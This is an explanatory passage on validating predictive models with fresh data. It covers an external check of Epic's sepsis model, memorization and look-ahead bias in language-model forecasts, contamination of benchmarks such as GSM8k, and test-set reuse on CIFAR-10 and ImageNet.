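Hospitals often buy models they cannot inspect, but they have patient records the vendor has never seen. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software, developed a model that warns of sepsis and gave hospitals figures on its performance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model on 38,455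 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

The Michigan researchers measured how often Epic's model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Epic's documents reported 76% to 83%, and the researchers found 63%. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

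Overfitting may explain only part of the difference. A hospital's patients may differ from those in the vendor's data, and the researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic. Arthur would want to know about either kind of failure, since he cares about how well the model works on his own cases. To discover the problem, the hospital needed only records that had played no part in building the model, and nobody had to accuse the vendor of dishonesty.

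### Language models and the past

Old data are nearly useless for testing a language model's forecasts, because the model was trained on much of the public record. If someone asks a model trained in 2025 to forecast American unemployment for 2019, an accurate answer may come from good reasoning about what people knew in 2018, or from the 2019 figure in its training data. Economists call the second case look-ahead bias.

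Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that language models could recall exact values of economic and financial data from before their training data ended, but observed no recall for later dates. Telling a model to ignore anything after a certain date did not prevent recall. Hiding names and dates did not reliably prevent it either, because the models could infer the company or period from a little context. They argue that a correct answer about the training period is equally consistent with skill and with memory, so no number of such answers can establish that a model can forecast. The black-box argument about lookup tables applies here too, even though nobody built the table deliberately.

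Public benchmarks have the same weakness, since their questions and answers end up in training data. Researchers can measure the effect by testing models on new questions of the same kind. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8k, a widely used set of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). On about 1,000 new problems, some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower than on the old ones. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to lose more. The strongest models of the time lost little, and every model could solve many of the new problems.

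*MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) avoids the difficulty by testing models on mathematics competitions as soon as the questions come out. It found strong signs that models had already seen the questions from one popular 2024 competition, but the best models also did well on hard new questions. In both projects, the old scores exaggerated the ability of some models more than others, so they are a poor basis for choosing between providers, even if most of the ability is real.

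### Public test sets reused for years

The strongest evidence that known data can remain informative comes from image recognition. For about a decade, researchers tested their models on the same public images and kept the designs that scored best, which many people expected to have inflated the scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new CIFAR-10 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and found that accuracy dropped by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). A larger study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), found drops of 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet.

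*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* concludes that the new images were slightly harder and that years of reusing the old ones had done little harm. Overfitting to the old images would also produce drops of this size, but it should have affected the newest models most, since their designers had the longest history of scores to learn from. Instead, the newest models were affected least. The order of the models hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones.

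One reason may be that choosing among models by their scores extracts little information from a large test set. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If researchers had fixed a million models in advance and scored them all, then by Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, every score would be within about 3 percentage points of that model's true accuracy. Real researchers adjust their models after seeing scores, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that ordinary selection has to go on for a very long time before scores overstate accuracy by much.

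None of this protects Arthur from Merlin. The test set stayed informative because the researchers trained their models on other images and used it only for scoring, although anyone could download CIFAR-10's test labels and train on them. Merlin can instead store the test images with their labels in a table, which would score 100% on the old CIFAR-10 test set and about 10% on the new one. If Arthur judged the table by the pattern among the honest models, he would wrongly expect it to classify new images better than any of them.
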